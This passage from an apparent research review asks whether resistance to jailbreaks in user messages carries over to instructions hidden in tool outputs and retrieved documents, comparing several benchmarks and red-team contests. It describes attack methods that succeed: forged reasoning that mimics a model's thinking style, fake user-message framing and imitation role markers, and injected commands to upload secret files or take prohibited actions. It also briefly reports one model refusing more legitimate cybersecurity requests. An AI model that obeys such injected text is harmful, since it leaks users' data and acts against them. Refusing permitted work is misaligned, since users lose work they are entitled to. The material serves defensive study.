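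Even without that experiment, premise 2 fails as a general rule. Its upper bound may hold for commands given to models that have learned to ignore orders in tool results, but it does not hold for attackers who benefit from being believed, such as a student whose work a model grades, a spammer trying to pass a filter or a seller whose product page a shopping agent reads. In these applications, a low success rate in user messages does not show that the rate will be low in tool results.

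### Harmless documents and harmful requests

Outside text can also change a model's behavior even when it contains no commands or false statements. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the passages and to 9.2% with them. Eight of the 11 models changed markedly, nearly always for the worse.

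Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained the harmful answer, so harmful passages can't be the whole explanation. When the passages were safe, Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9%, and GPT-4o's was 11.4%, up from 3.6% without passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Sometimes a model used harmless information harmfully, as when it turned an article on how police track cars into advice for escaping them. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarize sources differs from the examples in safety training, so the model treats it as an ordinary task.

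The prompts put the documents and the question together, so the experiment doesn't compare roles. It shows that a refusal rate measured on questions alone may not hold once an application adds documents, whatever label it gives them.

A later study found a weaker effect. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of leaving the choice to a search program, and checked that the on-topic documents did not answer the question. The table gives the share of replies to 346 harmful questions that contained the information the question asked for:

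| Model | No documents | Random documents | On topic, without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Documents that contained the answer made every model far more likely to give it, even though all of them came from Wikipedia. On-topic documents without the answer had little effect or made models safer by this measure. According to automated judges, on-topic documents clearly made replies more harmful only for Qwen-2.5-7B. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the answer and then gave one from memory, which is the behavior An and colleagues described.

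Random documents produced the safest replies, so a longer prompt does not by itself weaken refusals. But in many of those refusals, the models said only that the documents lacked the information. Phi-4 declined one question on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but when it had articles about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. A refusal based on missing information offers little protection, because it disappears once the model has a document containing that information.

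The two studies used different models and defined a safe document differently. An and colleagues counted a passage as safe unless two automated judges both found a harmful answer in it, so some "safe" passages may have contained part of one. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that harmless documents weaken some models' refusals and documents with the answer weaken them much more.

Retrieved documents can make jailbreaks less effective, even though they make unsafe answers to plain harmful questions more common. An and colleagues used automated searches to find text that, when added to the end of a question, made Llama-3-8B answer questions it had refused. These endings usually worked without documents, but most failed once the prompt included retrieved passages. Endings found with the documents in place did better, but lost some of their effect because adding them to the question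 changed which passages the software retrieved. Testing only the bare model would therefore overestimate the danger from the first set of endings and underestimate how often the complete application gives unsafe answers to plain questions.

The models' safety ranking was more stable than the rates. An and colleagues found that the models that were safer without documents were mostly safer with them too. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which looked safe with documents largely because it was poor at finding information in them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found another exception, Qwen-2.5-7B, which ranked third of five for safety without documents and last with on-topic documents.

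## Whether a model that resists users also resists tool outputs

Premise 3, that models robust in one role are robust in others, depends on the models' safety ranking being stable in the way An and colleagues found for theirs. Testing the premise requires scores for many models in at least two roles.

### Rules that users challenge and tasks that tools interrupt

IH-Benchmark provides such scores. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer generated 2,688 scenarios from templates and ran each five times on 32 model configurations. These cover 24 models, since several were tested at more than one reasoning setting. Two instructions conflict in 2,323 of the scenarios, and the rest are controls without a conflict.

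In the user track, the system message sets a rule and the user asks for something that would break it. For example, the rule might ban a word, and the user either asks the model to say it or asks an innocent-looking question whose natural answer contains it. In the tool track, the user asks for an ordinary task, such as a summary of the latest emails, and the tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. The model passes if it doesn't follow that instruction.

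Some tool scenarios start from a fixed conversation in which a tool has already returned text containing an injected instruction. In others, the model works as a coding, shopping or health-support agent in a simulated application and chooses its own tool calls. The models reached the injected instruction in 98.3% of those runs, so few runs passed merely because the model never saw it. To test whether models were passing by refusing to do anything, McCauley and colleagues had a judge model check 10,000 passing replies from the tool track, and 96% had completed all or most of the user's task.

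### What a correlation of 0.83 allows

The two scores correlated at 0.83 across the configurations, but average compliance was 15 points lower in the tool track. These are seven of the 32:

| Configuration | User track | Tool track |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 92.3% | 77.7% |
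| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemma 4 31B score within a point of each other in the user track but almost 39 points apart in the tool track. A model's score in the user track doesn't carry over to the tool track, and using it as an estimate can give a figure that is too high or too low. Qwen 3 235B scores 55 points lower in the tool track than in the user track, while five configurations, four of them Claude models, do better against tool injections than against users.

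Even with a correlation of 0.83, a model's user score predicts its tool score only roughly. A straight line fitted to the 32 pairs of scores predicts a tool score of about 85% for Grok, which is 24 points too high, and 86% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 14 points too low. The line's typical error is about 15 points.

Much of the correlation also comes from the weak models. Among the fourteen configurations that score above 90% in the user track, it falls to about 0.26. In 40 of the 91 possible pairs of these fourteen, the configuration that does better against users does worse against tools, which is close to the half expected by chance. Across all 32 configurations, the order reverses in only 87 of 496 pairs. A buyer will usually be choosing among the strong models, and for those the user score does little to predict which is safer for reading email.

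All ten configurations that score below 80% in the user track score 66% or lower in the tool track. In this benchmark, poor resistance to users is therefore a good reason to reject a model for work with outside text, but good resistance is a weak reason to accept one.

Some of the correlation may reflect who made the model. Closed models average 88.7% and 79.3% on the two tracks, while open-weight models average 78.6% and 55.5%. A developer that works on one kind of robustness probably works on the other too, which would produce a correlation even if training a model to resist users did not help it resist tool outputs.

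### Response formats and confidential information

The average gap of 15 points conceals large differences between kinds of request. McCauley and colleagues sorted the conflicts by what the higher-ranking instruction protects:

| What is at stake | User track | Tool track |
|---|---|---|
| Response format, such as language or capitals | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness of reported information | 84.5% | 66.7% |
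| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| The details of a permitted tool call | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| The user's own task | not tested | 66.6% |

The gap almost disappears for confidential information. It reverses for permission to use tools, mainly because models in the user track follow a system message banning every tool call only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool.

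The gap is widest for response format. When a web page or an email asks for the reply in another language, the models keep to the user's request only 45.9% of the time. GPT-4o protected confidential information from tool injections in 99.6% of cases, but the response format in only 30.5%. It was also one of the models that never followed Kaya and colleagues' poisoned passage, which asked for a web search, when it arrived as a tool result. A researcher who tested only such requests could easily have concluded that GPT-4o ignores instructions in tool results.

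Safety training may explain the difference. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose harmless requests, so that refusals would reflect the hierarchy, but they acknowledge that some may overlap with behavior that developers train against. A model might refuse to send someone else's support tickets to a stranger because that looks suspicious wherever the instruction appears, but it can only reject an instruction to write in capitals by recognizing that tool results have no authority. If so, the format score is the better measure of whether a model has learned the rule, and the average model applies it about half the time.

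However, some of the 30-point difference between the categories could come from the applications rather than from what the injected text asks for. The disclosure score comes from only 48 scenarios in two simulated applications, while the format score comes from 576 scenarios. Each category still counts for a sixth of the track score.

Averages can also hide a change within one model. Turning on reasoning raised Grok 4.20's score from 71.7% to 92.7% in the user track and from 53.2% to 61.2% in the tool track, so it seems to have helped in both. In the tool track, however, these are the separate scores:

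| Grok 4.20, tool track | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Response format | 3.6% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 23.5% | 75.8% |
| Confidential information | 87.9% | 46.7% |
| Which tools the model may use | 82.3% | 46.2% |

With reasoning, Grok became much better at ignoring injected instructions about its answer and much worse at ignoring those that would leak data or trigger actions. Most companies would consider that worse overall. Neither change is visible in the user score or the overall tool score. The GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 models improved with reasoning in every tool category, so the effect seems specific to Grok.

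### Warnings and disguises

The tool score of 61.2% for Grok is itself an average over three versions of the system message. One has no warning about tool outputs, one tells the model briefly to treat them as untrusted, and one explains prompt injection in detail. Average compliance over all models rose from 63.4% to 69.3% and then 76.2%, but individual models responded very differently:

| Configuration | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
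|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |

Grok and Nova look equally unsafe without a warning, but Grok is 54 points better than Nova when given a detailed one. A company that already puts a detailed warning in its system message would therefore learn little from a test that leaves it out.

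Changes to the prompt made Qwen much better at resisting users but did little to make it resist tool outputs. In the user track, a plainly stated rule held against direct requests 33.1% of the time. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 70.6%, and a scripted refusal raised it to 82.0%. In the tool track, Qwen followed nearly every injected instruction even with the detailed warning. The two kinds of added text differ, since one strengthens a particular rule and the other gives general advice about a source. Still, a developer who saw how well Qwen responded to stricter rules would have no reason to expect it to fail so often with tool results.

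McCauley and colleagues also presented each injected instruction in four ways. Models stuck to the user's request 75.4% of the time when the instruction simply followed the real content. The rate fell to 69.6% when formatting made the tool's output seem to end before the instruction. It stayed there when the injected text also acknowledged the real content, and fell to 64.0% when the text then asked the model to set the user's task aside.

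Grok again went the other way, rising from 50.6% with the plain version to 77.2% with the most elaborate one, while Nova fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. An open request to abandon the task may make an injection easier for some models to recognize. The gap between the two models grew from about 4 points to about 65, so a ranking by resistance to tool injections depends partly on how the tester wrote the injections. That limits how well any user score could predict that ranking.

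The phrasing of the user's harmless request had a small effect. Models resisted injections 67.7% of the time when the user named the tool to use and 71.6% when the user described only the result they wanted. McCauley and colleagues suggest that a clear goal may help a model return to its task after reading the poisoned text.

### Two different sets of conflicts

The two tracks differ in almost everything about the conflict as well as in the role, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the role. The request in the user track breaks an explicit rule, while the injected instruction in the tool track often breaks no stated rule, and the model should ignore it only because nobody with authority gave it. Moving these injections into the user message would also change the right answer, since the model should obey a user who asks, for example, for a reply in capitals.

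A matched version would need a rule in the system message that forbids the behavior no matter who asks for it. The researcher could put the same request, such as a request to leave the price out of a product summary, in the user message for half the trials and in the product page for the other half. The model should refuse in both cases, so the correct response wouldn't depend on the role.

The tests of accuracy and completeness come closest to this design. Both tracks include requests to do four things: falsely report that a tool failed, misrepresent what it returned, leave out details, and invent details. Compliance in this category was 84.5% against users and 66.7% against tool injections. But the wording differs between the tracks, and the tool track includes three other kinds of request, so the 18-point gap is only a rough guide to the result of a matched test.

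The average gap also depends on the mix of tests. With more formatting requests, tool results would look even more dangerous relative to user messages, while with only tool-permission tests, user messages would look more dangerous. Each scenario has only one user turn, so the scores don't cover injections that a model reads early in a long session and acts on later.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, covers a wider range of roles. Its 3,538 examples span nine tasks and four levels of authority: system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. That figure pools conflicts between different levels, so it measures how well a model handles the hierarchy as a whole and can't support or refute premise 3.

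### One list of harmful actions, two routes

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tried to make teams of AI agents carry out 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files or buying something without permission. The agents worked in simulated applications, including a travel planner and a small software company. In one experiment the attacker added an order to the user's instruction, and in another put a similar order in a tool's output.

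The published overall averages aren't quite comparable, because one of the five applications has no tools and therefore no tool attacks. These are the average attack success rates in the four applications that both experiments used:

| Model | Through the user's instruction | Through tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| Llama-8B | 48.4% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 58.3% | 37.7% |
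| Qwen2.5 | 64.4% | 59.4% |
| Llama-70B | 67.7% | 30.9% |

All six models resisted tool outputs better than user instructions, the opposite of the average result in IH-Benchmark. The models' rankings on the two tests were only moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.54, and six models are too few to tell that apart from chance. Command-R was the most robust against both. Llama-70B was the least robust against user instructions but the third most robust against tool outputs.

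The gap also varied with the application. In the software company, tool attacks were less successful on every model, and the success rate against Qwen3 fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. In the personal assistant, the rate against Qwen3 rose from 46.9% to 73.5%. Tool attacks were more successful in seven of the 24 combinations of model and application.

The design may make it easier for attacks to succeed through user messages than through tool outputs. Only certain agents in each team can use a given tool, so an order hidden in one tool's output often has to pass from the agent that read it to another that can act on it. The tool version of the attack names the second agent and asks for the order to be passed to it, so its wording also differs from the user version. Tool attacks might succeed more often in an application with a single agent, which wouldn't have this extra step.

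### When people write the attacks

Tests with fixed attack texts measure resistance to those texts, and results can differ considerably in public competitions, where thousands of people revise their attacks as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their deployment rules, using 22 models from eight developers. They could attack directly in the chat or indirectly through data that the agent read.

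| Goal of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. A risk estimate based only on direct attacks would have been far too low for these agents.

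However, the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the role. The direct and indirect attacks used different scenarios, and a fourth kind of goal, making the agent adopt a harmful objective, had direct attacks only. Participants competed for prize money and could concentrate on whatever worked, so a few easy indirect scenarios might have attracted many sessions. The rates also count successes per session, and a session could include several messages. The competition's organizers counted 12.7% of sessions as successful, but only 3.4% of attempts succeeded (about 62,000 of 1.8 million).

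These results show the opposite pattern from Nöther and colleagues', and several differences could explain this. The contest used mostly commercial models, which their developers had trained to refuse bad requests from users, while Nöther and colleagues' comparison of the two routes covers only open-weight models. If that training applies mainly to user messages, it would lower the direct rate and leave the indirect rate high, as Kaya and colleagues' explanation for narrow training would predict. Contest participants could also tailor each hidden instruction to the data around it.

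A later competition tested only indirect attacks, on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Gray Swan and research partners, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

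Claude Opus 4.5 is also in IH-Benchmark, where it scored 100% in the tool track. Both results can be right, because the contestants adapted their attacks to the model, whereas the benchmark uses fixed templates. Despite the perfect score, one in 200 attempts by a determined attacker could still succeed, and such an attacker can send many emails. Premise 3 is therefore hardest to test among the best models, whose benchmark scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

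### The same harmful request with and without tools

A model can also change its answer to a user when it has tools, even if no outside text is adversarial. Developers often test refusals in a plain chat and then deploy the model as an agent. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested ActorAttack, an automated jailbreak that unfolds over several messages, on 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model was given simulated tools, the attack failed on 32 of the 102 requests where it had succeeded without them, and succeeded on 42 where it had failed.

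The overall rate rose only slightly, from 51% to 56%, even though the outcome changed for 74 requests. Two other jailbreaks became less effective with tools. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, fell from 91% to 78%, and X-Teaming, which plans and revises its messages, fell from 76% to 55.5%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the slow buildup both attacks need.

Some of the changes would have happened without tools, because the attacking model can write a different conversation each time. Two implementations of Crescendo, both without tools, disagreed on 37 of the 200 requests, and 48 changed when tools were added. The drop in the average is therefore better evidence than the number of requests that switched. The target was a small open-weight model, so the experiment doesn't show how larger commercial agents behave.

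### The roles that published evaluations cover

Buyers who can't run their own tests have to rely on published ones, which often cover only one role. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that an industry consortium is developing as a common standard. Eight open-weight systems received 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

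Each trial consists of one text prompt and one reply, and the attacker controls only the prompt. The benchmark excludes tool-using systems, longer conversations and attempts to extract a system prompt, limits that Maple and colleagues state clearly. It therefore measures resistance to jailbreaks in the user role. Its grades don't measure how the same systems would respond to a poisoned web page.

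One of its results is a reason for particular caution about other roles. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain harmful prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that these systems may refuse in response to the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. Such a system could look very robust against known jailbreaks in user messages, but that wouldn't show whether it would respond to the same style in a tool result, or resist an injection written in an ordinary style.

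Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, cover more topics. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes the test of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Anthropic's cards treat harmful requests and prompt injections separately. For example, the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has one chapter on harmlessness and another on agentic safety, which includes prompt injection, according to the contents listed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

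The distinction between resisting users and resisting tool outputs matters because the two can differ within one model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It also reports problems in some areas of child safety, which it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt of its chat application, claude.ai. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 did. When given cybersecurity requests through Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

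Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its behavior. A company that builds on the model with its own system prompt doesn't get those instructions automatically, so even a result for the user role depends on the system prompt.

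## How models tell roles apart internally

Moving a text from one role to another sometimes changes a model's response completely and sometimes hardly at all. Suppose the review in the kettle shop's conversation ends with a request to answer in French, and the assistant switches to French. The model may have wrongly classified the reviewer's request as the customer's, or it may have correctly classified it as part of a review and followed it anyway.

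These two failures affect transfer differently. If models misidentify who is speaking, an attack's success depends mostly on which role the text resembles, and the role label has little effect. If they identify the role correctly, success depends on how they were trained to treat text in that role, which may differ between roles. Replies alone can't show which failure occurred, because the model answers in French either way. Ye and colleagues therefore looked in the model's activations for the role it had assigned to the text.

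### A classifier that learns only the label

Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, labeled as system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning, which many chat templates mark separately. They ran the copies through a model and trained a probe to identify the label from a single token's activation. All five copies contain the same words, so the probe can't use topic or writing style to tell them apart. They also excluded the marker tokens and added filler text so that a token's position wouldn't reveal its role.

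For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role, and the probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness" and define similar scores for the other roles. The score for a longer text is the average of its tokens' scores.

The first test of the probe used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The probe had not been trained on conversations, so this was a good sign that it measured something real. The reasoning still scored 83% after every label was removed, though this should have left the probe with nothing to detect. When the whole conversation was put into a single user message, the reasoning scored 85% and its Userness was only 2%.

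Their explanation is that the model has no separate internal features for "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". The label and the style both shift the activations in the same direction, and the style shifts them further.

They found the same pattern in 200 real conversations on four open-weight models. The important condition for prompt injection is the one in which messages written by users carry a tool label:

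| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness dropped by only 3 to 12 points in the middle column, whereas it would have dropped to almost nothing if the label determined the perceived role. Assistant-style text was even less sensitive to the label, keeping an assistant score of 85–98% under the tool label.

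Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but their probe scores don't quite establish that. The probe combines whatever distinguishes the labels on neutral web text into one score. In a real user message, style could affect that score much more than the label does, even if the activations still contain information about both. A classifier trained on real messages placed under deliberately wrong labels could test whether the activations still reveal which label a message was given. This test would not show whether the model uses that information.

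### Text that imitates the model's reasoning

If style determines the perceived role, an attacker should be able to exploit a model's reliance on its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgery imitates the target model's reasoning style and concludes that the request is allowed.

Without the forged reasoning, six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three GPT-5 models complied 17–52% of the time. Forged reasoning also worked in the tool role. When a web page contained an ordinary command to upload a secret file, most of the models obeyed it 0–2% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b obeyed it 26% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning, all of them obeyed 56–70% of the time.

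The forged arguments probably worked more because of their style than because they were persuasive. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When a second model reworded each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the typical style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one common two-word phrase lowered success by 19 points, and replacing the clipped sentence structure with a normal one lowered it by 35.

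The probe's scores changed along with the success rates. On gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning in a user message averaged a reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The reworded versions scored 29%. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by this score, success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of that range reflects the difference between the original and reworded versions, since the 626 attempts include both.

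### Claims about who is speaking

A fake user command in a web page is a more common attack than forged reasoning, but users have no uniform style to imitate or remove. Ye and colleagues instead kept one command fixed, to upload a secret file, and wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions said the command came from the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some imitated the message formatting of other models. They measured Userness only on the command, so the words they scored were identical in every trial.

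In 1,000 trials with an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Of all the frames, 24% attributed the command to the user, but every frame in the top 5% by Userness did. Stating that the command came from the user, which anyone can do, moved it toward the user role inside the model.

Such frames might work better for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that also included the declared source. Among frames declaring the same source, a 10-point increase in Userness went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high (the coefficient was 6.01, and e^0.601 ≈ 1.8). This is good evidence that Userness is more than a proxy for the declared source. It is still a correlation, because the experiment changed the frames and not the activations, and a frame that looks more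 like a real message boundary could raise both Userness and success.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probe to two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They measured how strongly 2,000 attacks hidden in external content and 1,000 harmless texts registered as system messages. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. The link between perceived role and attack success therefore also appears in models that Ye and colleagues did not test, though it is weak on Gemma.

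Another signal, which measures how far certain attention heads shift away from the user's task, did better. It reached 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest this signal is closer to the point where the injected text starts to shape the response. Role confusion may therefore be one of several contributors to an attack's success.

### Position and the system role

Position competes with the label as a cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labeled system message 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabeled text at the start had a system score near 100%, and the score declined almost steadily from there. The labeled system message scored about 5%, much like the unlabeled text just before it. Even when the system message came first, its score fell quickly from one token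 to the next.

This might help explain why models often fail to give system messages priority. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of the system score to Userness to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' study. The ratio predicted this better than the number of tokens did (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.59), but it left much of the outcome unexplained.

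The result may be specific to gpt-oss. OpenAI reserves the system role for its own standard message, which comes at the start, so little in training would have taught the model to distinguish the label from the position. Laddha and colleagues compared developer messages with user messages and found that the developer label does have an effect late in the stream. Ye and colleagues note that training on system messages varies widely between models, and they leave other models to future work.

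### What this predicts for transfer

If models identify roles more by cues that anyone can imitate than by the role label, text that sounds like a trusted role should have about the same effect in every role. Neutral text has no such cues, so its effect should depend more on the label. Premise 1, that the response depends little on the role, would then hold for imitations but not for neutral text.

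Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, provide a test of the first half on recent commercial models. Their injections imitate a user message in two ways at once, through the wording and through the formatting that separates messages. The imitation markers are only ordinary text, since software prevents real ones from appearing inside a message, so a model that relied on the real markers would never be fooled. For each malicious task in a set of office scenarios from AgentDojo, they measured how often the model carried it out when the user asked for it, and how often when the request was in a tool result:

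| Model | Requested by the user | Injected in a tool result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Four of the six models followed the imitation in the tool result about as often as a real request from the user, and the other two followed it roughly two-thirds as often. In a second set of tests, the injected task came from the same pool of everyday tasks as the user's own, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The attack then succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

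*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* also tested GPT-5.4, which followed none of the attacks in tool outputs. Those attacks also came from AgentDojo tests but used different wording. The contrast with 47.8% fits the prediction, although the two studies differ in other ways. For example, Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result, and some real applications would filter them.

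The second half of the prediction also has some support. Syed and Yasaei's malicious requests worked on Qwen3 Next 80B about twice as often in user messages as in text attached to tools. Kaya and colleagues' product comment worked on GPT-4o as a user message but never as a tool result. Neither team tried to make its text sound like a user, so the label could have a large effect.

Kaya and colleagues' forged messages are harder to reconcile with the theory. Their text announced new rules for the chatbot, as a system message would, yet on OpenAI's models it often worked under the system label and almost never under the user label. If resemblance outweighed the label, the gap should have been small. Position can't explain the gap, because the text came at the end of the conversation in both cases. The missing message boundary in the user condition could explain some of the gap, but probably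 not all. Commercial models of 2025 must therefore have used the label in some way.

A weaker version of the theory could still be true, in which models combine several cues and the weights depend on the model and the kind of text. Ye and colleagues probed only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside a company can probe its closed models. Linear probes also assume that roles correspond to directions in the activations. In an essay about their paper, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell report that user and assistant text were clearly separable with linear probes in all the models they tried, but reasoning was clearly separable in fewer of them. Much of their evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, which suits the method because it separated every role unusually well.

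### Different models rely on different cues

Edelman and colleagues argue for such a mixture. They asked models whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They tested misleading content alone by putting the text of several real messages from different roles into a single message, and misleading formatting alone by putting imitation markers inside messages of random web text.

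All the models made mistakes in at least one condition, but the mistakes differed. Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes when the formatting was fake, but hardly ever when the content was misleading. GPT-5.4 was more often wrong about misleading content. An attack that transfers between roles on one model may therefore not transfer on another, even if both models confuse roles equally often.

A model could identify the current role by finding the most recent real marker and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues show that a very small network could carry out this rule, but ordinary training does little to make a model learn it. In normal conversations, the style, formatting and real markers all indicate the same role, so a model that relies on any of them identifies the role correctly.

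They demonstrated this with a two-layer model. After training on correctly labeled artificial conversations, the model relied on content and ignored fake formatting. They then trained it on examples with misleading content. It learned to rely on formatting instead, but not to tell real markers from fake ones, so fake formatting alone now misled it. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also failed to generalize well. Training it against one kind of misleading cue made it resist new examples of that kind, but gave little or no protection against the other kind.

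### Recognizing roles or recognizing attacks

Ye and colleagues argue that models that confuse roles can still do well on prompt-injection benchmarks through memorization. A model that has seen many attempts to steal secret files learns to refuse such requests, whatever role they arrive in. Unlike real recognition of roles, memorization wouldn't protect the model against new attacks. As evidence, they cite tests in which human attackers, who revised their texts after each failure, reached success rates close to 100% on models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

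The high success rate of persistent attackers shows that the defense has gaps, but not what kind of defense it is. Attackers who revise their attempts could also be finding better imitations of a trusted role, or exploiting a model that recognizes the role of a text and follows its instructions anyway.

A matched test could separate the two explanations if it used harmless commands, which a model has no reason to refuse from a user:

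| Text | A model that recognizes roles | A model that recognizes attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Command unlike any known attack | Follows it from the user, ignores it in a tool result | Follows it in both |
| Harmless command worded like a known attack | Follows it from the user, ignores it in a tool result | Refuses it in both |

If a model followed new kinds of commands from users but consistently ignored the same commands in tool results, that would rule out memorization, because the model could only be using the role or something closely tied to it. The commands would have to include convincing imitations of user messages, since ordinary wording alone might reveal that the text belongs to a web page.

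Existing results are mixed on whether models distinguish roles or only recognize memorized attacks. In IH-Benchmark, GPT-4o protected confidential information from tool injections far better than it protected the user's response format, which looks like a defense against recognizable attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, however, had a perfect score there, which a memorized list of dangerous requests wouldn't explain, because many of the injections were harmless formatting requests. The results with Kaya and colleagues' forged messages are also hard to explain by memorization alone, because a model that recognized only the text would have refused it under the system label too. The model could have memorized combinations of text and label, but that would still require it to distinguish the labels.

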